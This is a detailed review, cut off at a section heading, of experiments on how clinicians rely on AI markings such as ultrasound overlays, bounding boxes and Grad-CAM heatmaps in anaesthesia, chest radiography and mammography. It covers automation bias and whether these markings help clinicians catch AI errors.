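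Bowness, Macfarlane and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, tested the overlay with 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in the technique. Each performed six scans on healthy volunteers, alternating between using the overlay and working without it. They found the correct view in 56 of 62 scans with the overlay and 47 of 62 without it. They correctly identified 89% of the structures with the overlay and 77% without it. Their confidence did not differ significantly, and scans took almost exactly as long with the overlay as without it.

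The anaesthetists could see the overlay while they named the structures, so they may have improved by copying its labels without checking the colours against the scan. Bowness and colleagues don't report separate results for scans on which the overlay was wrong. The experts who scored the scans could see when the anaesthetist was using the software. The software's maker funded the study and had employees working on it.

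A second study, *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* (Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues, 2022), measured the overlay's own accuracy. Three experts judged each of 720 recorded videos, and the majority found the overlay right for 93.5% of 1,624 structures. It coloured the wrong place for 48 structures and missed another 57.

Of the 48 misplaced colours, 33 were in views of the groin. There were 80 videos of that view, each showing two structures, so at least 17 videos contained a misplaced colour. Yet the experts judged that the overlay would make a failed injection less likely in 78 of the 80 videos, and more likely in only one. Noticing an error in the drawing therefore rarely led them to regard the overlay as harmful, perhaps because they considered the errors too small to matter or valued a rough pointer to the right area.

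The experts predicted the effect on an injection rather than observing it, which is typical of this research. *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound scanning in regional anaesthesia*, a review, counts ten evaluations of the usefulness of nerve-block AI based on opinion and four based on clinical outcomes.

Checking also becomes harder where experts disagree about the anatomy. In *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, Bowness, Morse and colleagues (2023) asked 19 experts to outline structures on the same 30 scans, then scored the overlap between outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). For arteries, the experts' outlines scored an average of 0.88 against each other and 0.86 against the AI's. For nerves, the averages were only 0.48 and 0.41.

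The overlay is hardest to verify on nerves, where an error could matter most because they are what the anaesthetist is trying to reach. For the radial nerve in the armpit, the AI's outline overlapped slightly more with the experts' outlines (0.27) than those did with each other (0.21). An anaesthetist who thinks the AI has coloured the wrong spot there can't assume another expert would agree.

### Several maps of the same eye scan

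*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system for eye scans that allowed for this kind of ambiguity by producing more than one drawing. Its first stage turned a three-dimensional scan of the retina into several maps, each a possible labelling of the tissues. Its second stage used only these maps to estimate the probabilities of different diagnoses and referral decisions. The system matched or exceeded experts, and splitting the work this way made it quicker to adapt to a different type of scanner.

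The second stage works from the maps, so a clinician who finds a mistake in them has a direct reason to doubt the referral. But that stage is a neural network, not a written rule like the one for tube depth, so a clinician who agrees with every label still can't work out by hand whether the referral follows from them. De Fauw and colleagues compared the system's decisions with experts' decisions, which does not test whether clinicians who see the maps catch the system's wrong referrals.

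A tube checker could also draw more than one possibility. If wires make it unclear whether the carina is 2.5 cm or 3.5 cm below the tube's tip, the software could mark both positions. The physician would then see that the tube is too low by one reading and correctly placed by the other, instead of seeing only a green overlay.

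## Boxes and outlines compared with bare verdicts

Bowness and colleagues compared the ultrasound overlay with no AI, but not with other forms of AI advice. Three chest X-ray experiments come closer to isolating the effect of marking the image, because each gave clinicians AI advice in more than one form. Their marks showed suspected disease, such as a lung nodule, rather than anatomical landmarks such as the carina.

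### Text, a confidence score and an overlay

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, asked ten radiologists to look for nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Tissue samples had confirmed a nodule in 81 of the patients, and CT scans had confirmed that the other 59 were clear. The radiologists read X-rays without AI and with three versions of the output from a commercial Annalise.ai product, in sessions four weeks apart.

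Tang and colleagues scored each condition by how well the radiologists separated films with nodules from normal ones (0.5 is chance):

| Display | Score | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 (significant) |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Text, confidence score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Only the plain text did better than no AI. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 when a confidence score was added and 0.80 when an overlay was added as well. The overlay never appeared without the confidence score. If either addition did harm, the confidence score is the more likely cause, because the large drop came with it.

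Even that ranking is uncertain. The text display was 0.05 above no AI and the display with a confidence score was 0.05 below, but only the first difference was statistically significant. The radiologists' results must therefore have varied much more with the confidence score.

The radiologists had 25 seconds for each film, which may have been too little time to use the fuller displays. This is a limitation when judging how much an overlay can help a careful reader, but less so for an intensive care physician, who may not spend much longer on a film.

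The score and the overlay appeared only when the AI predicted a nodule or mass. When it missed one, the radiologist saw the same output in all three versions, with no sign of the error on the image.

### A box around planted errors

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, deliberately introduced mistakes into the AI results, whereas Tang and colleagues used the mistakes a real AI made. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart.

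In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, the word "normal" or "abnormal" appeared in the corner of each film, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed they were testing several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every answer. The answers were right on 78 films. Eight films of healthy patients were labelled abnormal, and four films of patients with cancer were labelled normal.

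The AI gave the same answers in all three sessions that used it. In one, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. In the third, the results would again be kept, and a box marked the suspicious region whenever the AI's answer was "abnormal". The analysis excludes one radiologist who suspected the study's real purpose, leaving five.

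| Condition | Cancers missed, of those the AI called normal | Healthy patients sent for CT, of those the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI advice led to many errors in every version. Without AI, the radiologists correctly cleared the eight healthy patients 48.6% of the time. With a wrong "abnormal" result on record and no box, they did so only 14.0% of the time, which means the advice overturned at least 71% of their correct decisions. With the box, it overturned at least 60%. For the four patients with cancer, wrong advice overturned at least about 31% of correct decisions without the box and 18% with it. These are minimum estimates of over-reliance because they are net changes.

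The box therefore seems to have reduced the harm, but only the fall in missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%, was statistically significant, and it is the harder of the two reductions to explain. The box appeared only when the AI's answer was "abnormal", so none of the four films behind that figure had one. The radiologists saw the same film with the same word, "normal", in both sessions. On the eight films where a box surrounded a harmless region, and a radiologist could have looked inside it and disagreed, the drop from 86.0% to 80.5% could easily be chance.

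Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which they could then put into searching the supposedly normal ones. This is plausible, but practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% also amounts to only two or three of 20 readings, since five radiologists read four films each.

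The six readers in the study worked with the researchers and are co-authors of the paper. They also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient, and Bernstein and colleagues think this made the measured effects smaller than they would be in a hospital. The boxes clearly helped when the AI was right, since the radiologists caught more of the correctly flagged cancers with a box than without one.

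### When the AI's answer stays on file

Telling radiologists that the AI's result would be kept made them more likely to accept a false alarm. They sent 86.0% of the wrongly flagged healthy patients for CT, compared with 80.5% when told the result would be deleted, a significant difference. They also missed more cancers (33.0% compared with 26.7%), but this difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when anyone can later look up what it found.

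That feeling may be justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

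Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told about the AI's mistakes. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, only a third of jurors sided with the patient if they had learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. That error rate is the same kind of figure as the predictive value of a green verdict, so a hospital that records it to help physicians interpret the colour might also need it in court.

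Tube software raises the same issue. The comparisons that UCLA's radiologists added to their reports recorded every disagreement with the overlay. A physician who leaves a tube in place after a red alert knows that the alert could be used as evidence if the tube turns out to be too low. This puts pressure on physicians to accept red alerts, although more than half of those at UCLA were wrong. No one has tested whether that pressure changes what physicians do with tubes, and the effect in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment was only 5.5 percentage points.

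### Boxes or a typical example

In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other American institutions published a much larger experiment that tested whether the kind of explanation matters. It included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the 220 were still in residency training.

Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId, which the researchers described as comparable to an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and the researchers randomly varied which ones got the wrong advice. The physicians opened each X-ray first, asked for the advice when ready, and then accepted, edited or rejected it.

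The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two explanations. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical one of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found them similar.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
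| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, most of all on films where the finding was easy to overlook. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a typical example from another patient, which shows what a fracture looks like but not where to find this one. For a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), the figures were 97% and 80%.

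With wrong advice, the difference of 2.5 percentage points was not statistically detectable. If the readings are treated as independent, the data are consistent with boxes doing anything from lowering accuracy by about 11 points to raising it by about 6, so a harm as large as the 7.5-point benefit is still possible. The direction of the difference varied between films. When the AI reported pneumonia on a normal film, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes and 11 of 28 with an example gave the right answer. When it reported a nodule on the film with the broken rib, 6 of 27 physicians with boxes and 2 of 31 with an example were right.

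Across cases with right and wrong advice, physicians shown boxes were correct 75.7% of the time. The advice they received was right 75.3% of the time, so they would have done almost as well by accepting all of it. Physicians shown a typical example were correct 70.7% of the time, a little worse than the AI alone.

No group saw the advice without an explanation. The researchers set out to compare two common kinds of explanation, and they cite earlier work in which marked regions improved physicians' decisions compared with unexplained advice, as long as the advice was right. But without such a group, the 23.6% has no baseline. Boxes may have made wrong advice more or less convincing than words alone would have. The physicians also did not give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they may have made some of the same mistakes without it.

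### Quick agreement as a sign of trust

The Johns Hopkins researchers also measured *simple trust*, their term for reliance without verification. They calculated how far each final diagnosis agreed with the advice and divided this by the seconds the physician had spent considering it. Full agreement after 10 seconds therefore counts twice as much as full agreement after 20. Quick disagreement gives a large negative value, and slow decisions of either kind score near zero.

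Physicians showed more simple trust with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was right, they spent an average of 19.0 seconds with boxes and 22.7 seconds with a typical example. When it was wrong, they spent an average of 19.6 and 23.5 seconds. The researchers conclude that boxes may reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because physicians can be fast for more than one reason. A box shows the physician where to look, so checking it takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays. A physician who glances at the box, sees a fracture and agrees has verified the advice, but would score as high on simple trust as one who agreed without looking. It is more worrying that physicians with boxes spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. If the boxes had regularly exposed errors, one might expect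 some hesitation over wrong advice, and better accuracy than 23.6%.

ChestAId also stated its confidence, a random figure between 65% and 94% unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with an example only if the stated confidence was high (80% or more), while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers think the non-radiologists were swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while the radiologists distrusted typical examples shown with low confidence.

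However, to imitate a real system, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more classic examples when the stated confidence was high. The non-radiologists may have responded to the better box rather than the percentage. The stated confidence had no measurable effect on how sure physicians were of their own diagnoses.

### The display people like

Eight of the ten radiologists in Tang and colleagues' study preferred the version with text, confidence score and overlay, but they did no better with it than without AI. The Johns Hopkins physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful than advice with a typical example, but the boxes made them more accurate when the advice was right. In both studies, clinicians' opinions of a display were a poor guide to whether it improved their performance.

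In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 28 physicians and five medical students compared eight ways of explaining an AI diagnosis, along with no explanation. A box combined with a written report scored highest on every question. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.18 for being understandable and 3.82 for speeding up diagnosis, compared with 3.24 and 2.64 for no explanation.

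The participants also judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each display. Across all the displays, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. With the popular box and report, 32% of the answers were false and another 20% were partly false.

Clinicians sometimes perform best with the display they prefer. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, gave five trainee radiologists 249 emergency-department X-rays marked by Lunit's software. The software showed outlines with a confidence number, heatmaps coloured by confidence, or both. The trainees detected 68.2% of abnormal films with outlines, 70.3% with heatmaps and 71.5% with both, and they correctly passed about 89% of normal films with each display. Three of the five liked the combination best. They also found it the most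 tiring to look at, which might matter more after 200 films than it did in the experiment.

Wider reviews find a similar split between opinions and decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Highlighting the regions behind an AI's output often improved clinicians' opinion of it, but the effect on their decisions was less clear. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

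Small samples probably explain some of this inconsistency. Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that rule, the experiments by Bernstein and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues would both be high-risk, and Tang and colleagues' experiment has barely enough clinicians to avoid that rating.

### Whether the mark gives readers something to refute

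The three main experiments conflict less than they appear to from their headline results, because each compared the mark with a different alternative. Bernstein and colleagues compared a box with a single word, and the Johns Hopkins researchers compared boxes with a picture of another patient. Tang and colleagues compared each display with no AI, and their overlay always came with a confidence score that may itself have done harm. None of the experiments found that a mark made correct advice less useful than the same advice without a mark.

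The three experiments' results differ more when the advice is wrong, and here it matters who or what made the marks. Only Tang and colleagues showed marks that an AI had made. In the other two experiments, people decided what the supposed AI would find, and in the Johns Hopkins study three radiologists produced the explanations. An expert who has to draw a false box will probably choose a spot that looks suspicious. Real software can also mark a spot that no radiologist would consider, which readers might reject at once. Experiments with hand-made marks could therefore exaggerate how often clinicians are misled by false ones.

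Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, deliberately made their false boxes tempting by placing them on overlapping ribs or nipple shadows. Three radiologists read 180 films with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, 89% of their answers were right, compared with 72% without boxes. On 12 healthy films with a false box, they gave 23 right answers out of 36, compared with 31 without boxes.

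Most of that loss came from one radiologist, who read seven of the 12 films with false boxes correctly without the boxes and two with them. The other two radiologists each read all 12 correctly without the boxes, and 11 and 10 with them. All three saw the same boxes, so a false box that one reader can reject may mislead another.

Clinicians may need specialist knowledge to reject a false AI mark, even when it shows them exactly where to look. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. In the published examples, the false marks sit on harmless vessel variations that resemble aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without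 AI.

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that trainees can reject false marks, but that they also reject correct ones. On its own, Lunit's software wrongly flagged about 30% of the films without a significant abnormality, while the trainees who used it wrongly flagged about 11%. But the software detected 84.6% of the abnormal films, compared with 71.5% for the trainees with their best display. Because the trainees never read the films without AI, it is unclear how many of these decisions involved looking at a mark and disagreeing with it.

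Missed abnormalities are a different problem, because boxes usually mark only what the AI has found. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, 12 films showed a nodule but had no boxes. The radiologists gave 17 right answers out of 36 on these films in the session with boxes, compared with 20 in the session without. One radiologist went from eight right answers to two, apparently because they took the lack of a box as reassurance.

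Tube overlays can avoid this blind spot. If the software always draws the tip and the carina, the physician can check the drawing whether the verdict is green or red. In the chest X-ray experiments, an AI that missed a cancer or a nodule left no mark where it was wrong, so the results for missed disease are weak evidence of how often physicians would catch a false green verdict on a tube film. The false boxes are a closer comparison, and they give some reason for caution because clinicians often agreed with the AI's false findings even when they could see exactly where it had marked them.

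## Heatmaps when the AI is wrong

Unlike a box, which marks one definite region of an image, a heatmap has no sharp edges. Its colours often run from blue to red, and red means that an area strongly influenced the AI's output, not that the output is wrong. Developers can add a heatmap to a trained network without retraining it, which helps explain why so many systems have one.

### How Grad-CAM produces the colours

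One of the most widely used methods comes from *Grad-CAM* by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns. The last set of filters produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines the stack into a single picture:

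1. Take the network's score for one possible answer, such as "pneumonia".
2. For each feature map, calculate how much the score would change if a cell's value rose slightly, and average this over all the cells. The average is the map's weight.
3. In each cell, multiply every feature map's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

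Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and shows up brightly. A cell where the values are 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which is set to 0, so the cell stays dark.

The grid measured only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a network with a 10 by 10 grid. If an X-ray covers 40 cm, each cell of that grid spans 4 cm, the full length of the safe zone for a breathing tube. Enlarging the grid to fit the X-ray smooths its edges, so the heatmap looks more detailed than it is.

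For some common networks, the heatmap is just another way of presenting the score. These networks average each feature map and calculate the score directly from the averages. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the cells obey a simple equation:

sum of all cells = score − a constant

Chapagai and colleagues describe the heatmap as a rearrangement of the score, not independent evidence about it. If the network gives a high score to a disease that isn't there, the map has to be bright somewhere.

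In other networks, the averaging in step 2 can also put colour in the wrong place. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives examples from CT scans in which Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had relied on the wrong organ when it had not. A clinician who rejected the network's answer for that reason would be reacting to a fault in the heatmap.

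A physician can compare a drawn carina with the anatomy on the film, but a bright patch over the lower windpipe gives no point to measure from. The same patch could appear whether the software had judged the tube's depth correctly or misjudged it by 1 cm. It also doesn't show how sure the AI is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heatmaps the least effective explanation they saw, and one complained of not knowing "whether it's confident about its predictions".

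Heatmaps can still help people judge a network as a whole. Selvaraju and colleagues found that they helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. A developer who sees colour on the bones in hundreds of pneumonia films has good reason to investigate, but a physician looking at one film has much less evidence.

### Wrong answers with plausible heatmaps

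Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal individual errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then applied them to other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Of the findings the networks reported, 47% to 66% were false, depending on the network and the site.

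The researchers scored each heatmap's plausibility by dividing the share of the colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so evenly spread colour scores 1. The median score for their convolutional network was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false findings.

At the NIH, heatmap plausibility separated correct findings from false ones no better than chance, scoring 0.484 (chance is 0.5), while the network's confidence scored 0.646. Plausibility was more informative in Hanoi, at 0.618, but confidence still did better, at 0.685. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi findings with the higher confidence scores reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the more plausible heatmaps reduced that share to 50.3% in Hanoi and slightly increased it at the NIH.

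This measure of plausibility is crude because it counts colour on the wrong lung as plausible, which a radiologist would notice. Chapagai and colleagues also ran no experiment with clinicians. But a finer check would have a problem too, because heatmaps often miss disease that the network has correctly reported. At Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the disease in 68.7% of correct findings. A clinician who dismissed every finding whose brightest point lay outside that outline would discard almost a third of the correct ones.

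Heatmaps do worse on mammograms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark in which the brightest point of heatmaps from Grad-CAM and two related methods fell on the lesion only 30% to 41% of the time. Counting only cancers the network had detected barely changed these figures.

### A biased AI that highlighted the wrong features

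In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians could use heatmaps to recognise a bad AI. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's advice with a heatmap and 231 to see it without one, according to The Hospitalist.

Each clinician assessed nine cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73%. In six other cases, they also saw the AI's ratings of the three conditions.

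Jabbour and colleagues deliberately trained some models to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

| AI model | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
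|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%, without heatmaps and by about 9 points, to 63.9%, with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Heatmaps added about as much accuracy with the reasonably accurate AI (1.5 points) as with the biased one (2.2 points), so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

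These heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, which should have made them easier to distrust than most. But to use that clue, a clinician had to notice the colour on the bones, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its pneumonia rating was unreliable. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be biased by patient characteristics such as age. Those who rejected the rating still had to diagnose the patient themselves. A misplaced carina mark is simpler to correct, because the physician only has to measure again.

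### Altered categories on mammograms

A much smaller experiment had a far more encouraging result. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), six breast radiologists in Milan read the same 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

The AI graded each mammogram on a scale modelled on BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast finding is. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. This affected 60 mammograms, or 360 readings per session across the six radiologists. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist answered first and could then change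 the answer.

| Radiologists | Followed an altered category shown first | Changed their answer towards an altered category shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Two least experienced, no heatmap | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Two with medium experience, no heatmap | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Two most experienced, no heatmap | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six, no heatmap | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| All six, with heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

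Subtracting the other two pairs' figures from the totals gives the figures for the middle pair. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed 20.0% of the altered categories they saw first, less than half their earlier rate. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. Each experience level had only two people, so the differences between levels could reflect individual habits.

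Pesapane and colleagues call the errors in the first column automation bias, but some radiologists might have chosen the altered category without advice, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The unaided session covered the same mammograms, so its results could show how often that happened. The researchers call the errors in the second column anchoring bias, although radiologists who make them are abandoning their first answer rather than keeping it. These errors are close to what RSR measures. However, the first answer may already have been wrong in some of the 180 readings, in which case the rate of over-reliance among correct first answers would be higher than the table suggests.

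The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the raw counts, the odds of following an altered category shown first were 0.38 times as high with heatmaps as without, but the researchers' adjusted estimate was 0.56. Starting from 36.1%, the adjusted estimate would mean a fall to about 24%, rather than the 17.8% in the raw counts.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

If heatmaps had halved the harm in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with the biased AI would have been about 67% instead of 63.9%. Two features of the Milan experiment could explain its much better result.

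The heatmaps most likely belonged to the AI's original answers. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers altered the AI's recommendations, but mentions no change to the heatmaps. Grad-CAM works from the network's internal score, so changing the displayed category afterwards would not change the heatmap. If the AI had graded a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the category, the radiologist would have seen a more reassuring category beside a bright patch on the mass.

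A real AI error doesn't usually come with such a clue, because the same mistaken score produces both the answer and the heatmap. This was true of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models. A trace of the original answer may have helped the radiologists in Milan, but a hospital's AI could not provide one when it was wrong.

It is unclear how often the heatmap would have revealed that the category had been altered. A shift of one category is small, and a heatmap shows the location of the network's response more clearly than it shows how suspicious the finding is. If these heatmaps missed lesions as often as those in the mammography benchmark, many would have been poor guides even to the original category. The colours may simply have prompted the radiologists to look again.

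The order of the sessions is the other likely explanation. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 200 mammograms for the third time. Sessions were at least a month apart, but the experiment ran from March to June 2024, so the gaps averaged less than two months, and some readers may have remembered difficult cases. The radiologists had also just finished a session in which 30% of the AI's categories were altered, which could have led them to trust it less even though nobody had told them about the changes.

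Both kinds of error fell by similar amounts, 18.3 and 16.7 percentage points. Either the heatmaps or a general loss of trust in the AI could have caused this. On the unaltered mammograms, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists were evidently still using good advice. Practice could also explain some of that gain. A second group that repeated the AI session without heatmaps would have shown how much errors fall through repetition alone.

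Jabbour and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems because it compared separate, randomly assigned groups and its heatmaps came from the models that made the errors. It is therefore the better guide to what happens when a real AI is wrong. It doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Its participants also weren't radiologists, and breast specialists may be better at noticing when a heatmap highlights an odd place.

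### Heatmaps with and without a stated answer

Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of explainable AI for mammography and found that none had tested how explanations affected the people reading the mammograms. At least two such experiments did exist. In one, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists correct and incorrect AI suggestions with no, partial or extensive explanatory information.

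The other was a small German experiment, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* by Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022). Four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All were in BI-RADS category 4, meaning suspicious enough to biopsy, and biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. The software made its heatmaps by covering parts of the image in turn and recording how much the network's output changed, rather than by using Grad-CAM.

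The radiologists first answered without help, then saw the heatmap alone, and finally saw the network's answer and its certainty as well. They could change their classification at each step. Accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap alone and 77.8% with the answer and certainty added. Only the last improvement was statistically significant. When the radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time.

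The network's accuracy works out at about 73%, so the radiologists with full advice did better than either the radiologists or the network alone. That meets the demanding standard Fok and Weld set for explanations. But the heatmap may not have contributed to this result, since nobody saw the answer and certainty without the heatmap.

The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first because the colour lay mostly along the edge of the tumour, while they looked for features such as distorted tissue. Three of the four still considered them useful for checking the AI's quality. They reported revising their first answer when the network was 70% to 80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a plausible heatmap offers little protection against AI errors, because wrong answers often come with plausible heatmaps too.

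Wagner and Schlippe compared eight kinds of explanation, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. But the study included only one wrong AI diagnosis for each kind, so heatmaps could have done worst because their case was especially misleading.

An implausible heatmap can also lead clinicians to reject a correct answer. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), eight radiologists reassessed a lesion that they had all called benign. The AI correctly classified it as malignant, but seven thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This is a clear example of under-reliance, although it is a single case that the researchers chose because it was controversial.

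The same ultrasound system bases its diagnosis partly on standard BI-RADS terms for describing a lesion, which a radiologist can correct. When the eight radiologists changed the terms they considered wrong, the system recalculated its diagnoses. Its performance improved with some radiologists' corrections and worsened with others', but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The radiologists disagreed about some of the terms, much as physicians disagree about where the carina lies on a poor-quality chest X-ray.

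## Where clinicians look when the AI marks the image

The heatmap experiments recorded clinicians' answers, which don't show how the clinicians reached them. A radiologist who accepts a wrong verdict may have studied the right spot and misjudged it, or may never have looked there. Eye tracking can help researchers tell which happened.

### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical eye tracker, a small device in front of the screen with two infrared lights and a camera. The camera records the lights' reflections in the radiologist's eyes, and a computer uses them to calculate where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

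A reader's eyes jump from point to point on an image, and researchers call each pause a fixation. People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at, so a map of fixations shows roughly which parts of the image a reader examined closely. Researchers use this map to calculate how soon the reader first looked at a tumour, how long they looked at it (dwell time) and how much of the image they looked at (coverage).

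Coverage depends heavily on how each study defines it. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, counted the area within 2.5 degrees of each fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted those that the gaze path crossed or nearly touched. Typical values were about 10% in one study and well over half in the other, so only changes within a study mean much.

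A reader can also look at a tumour without recognising it. Researchers therefore divide missed tumours into search errors (the reader never looked there), recognition errors (the reader's gaze passed over it too briefly) and decision errors (the reader looked for long enough but dismissed it). A drawn carina could prevent a search error by directing the physician's eyes to the right part of the film, but it does not prevent a decision error in which the physician looks straight at a misplaced mark and accepts it.

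### How a mark can end a search early

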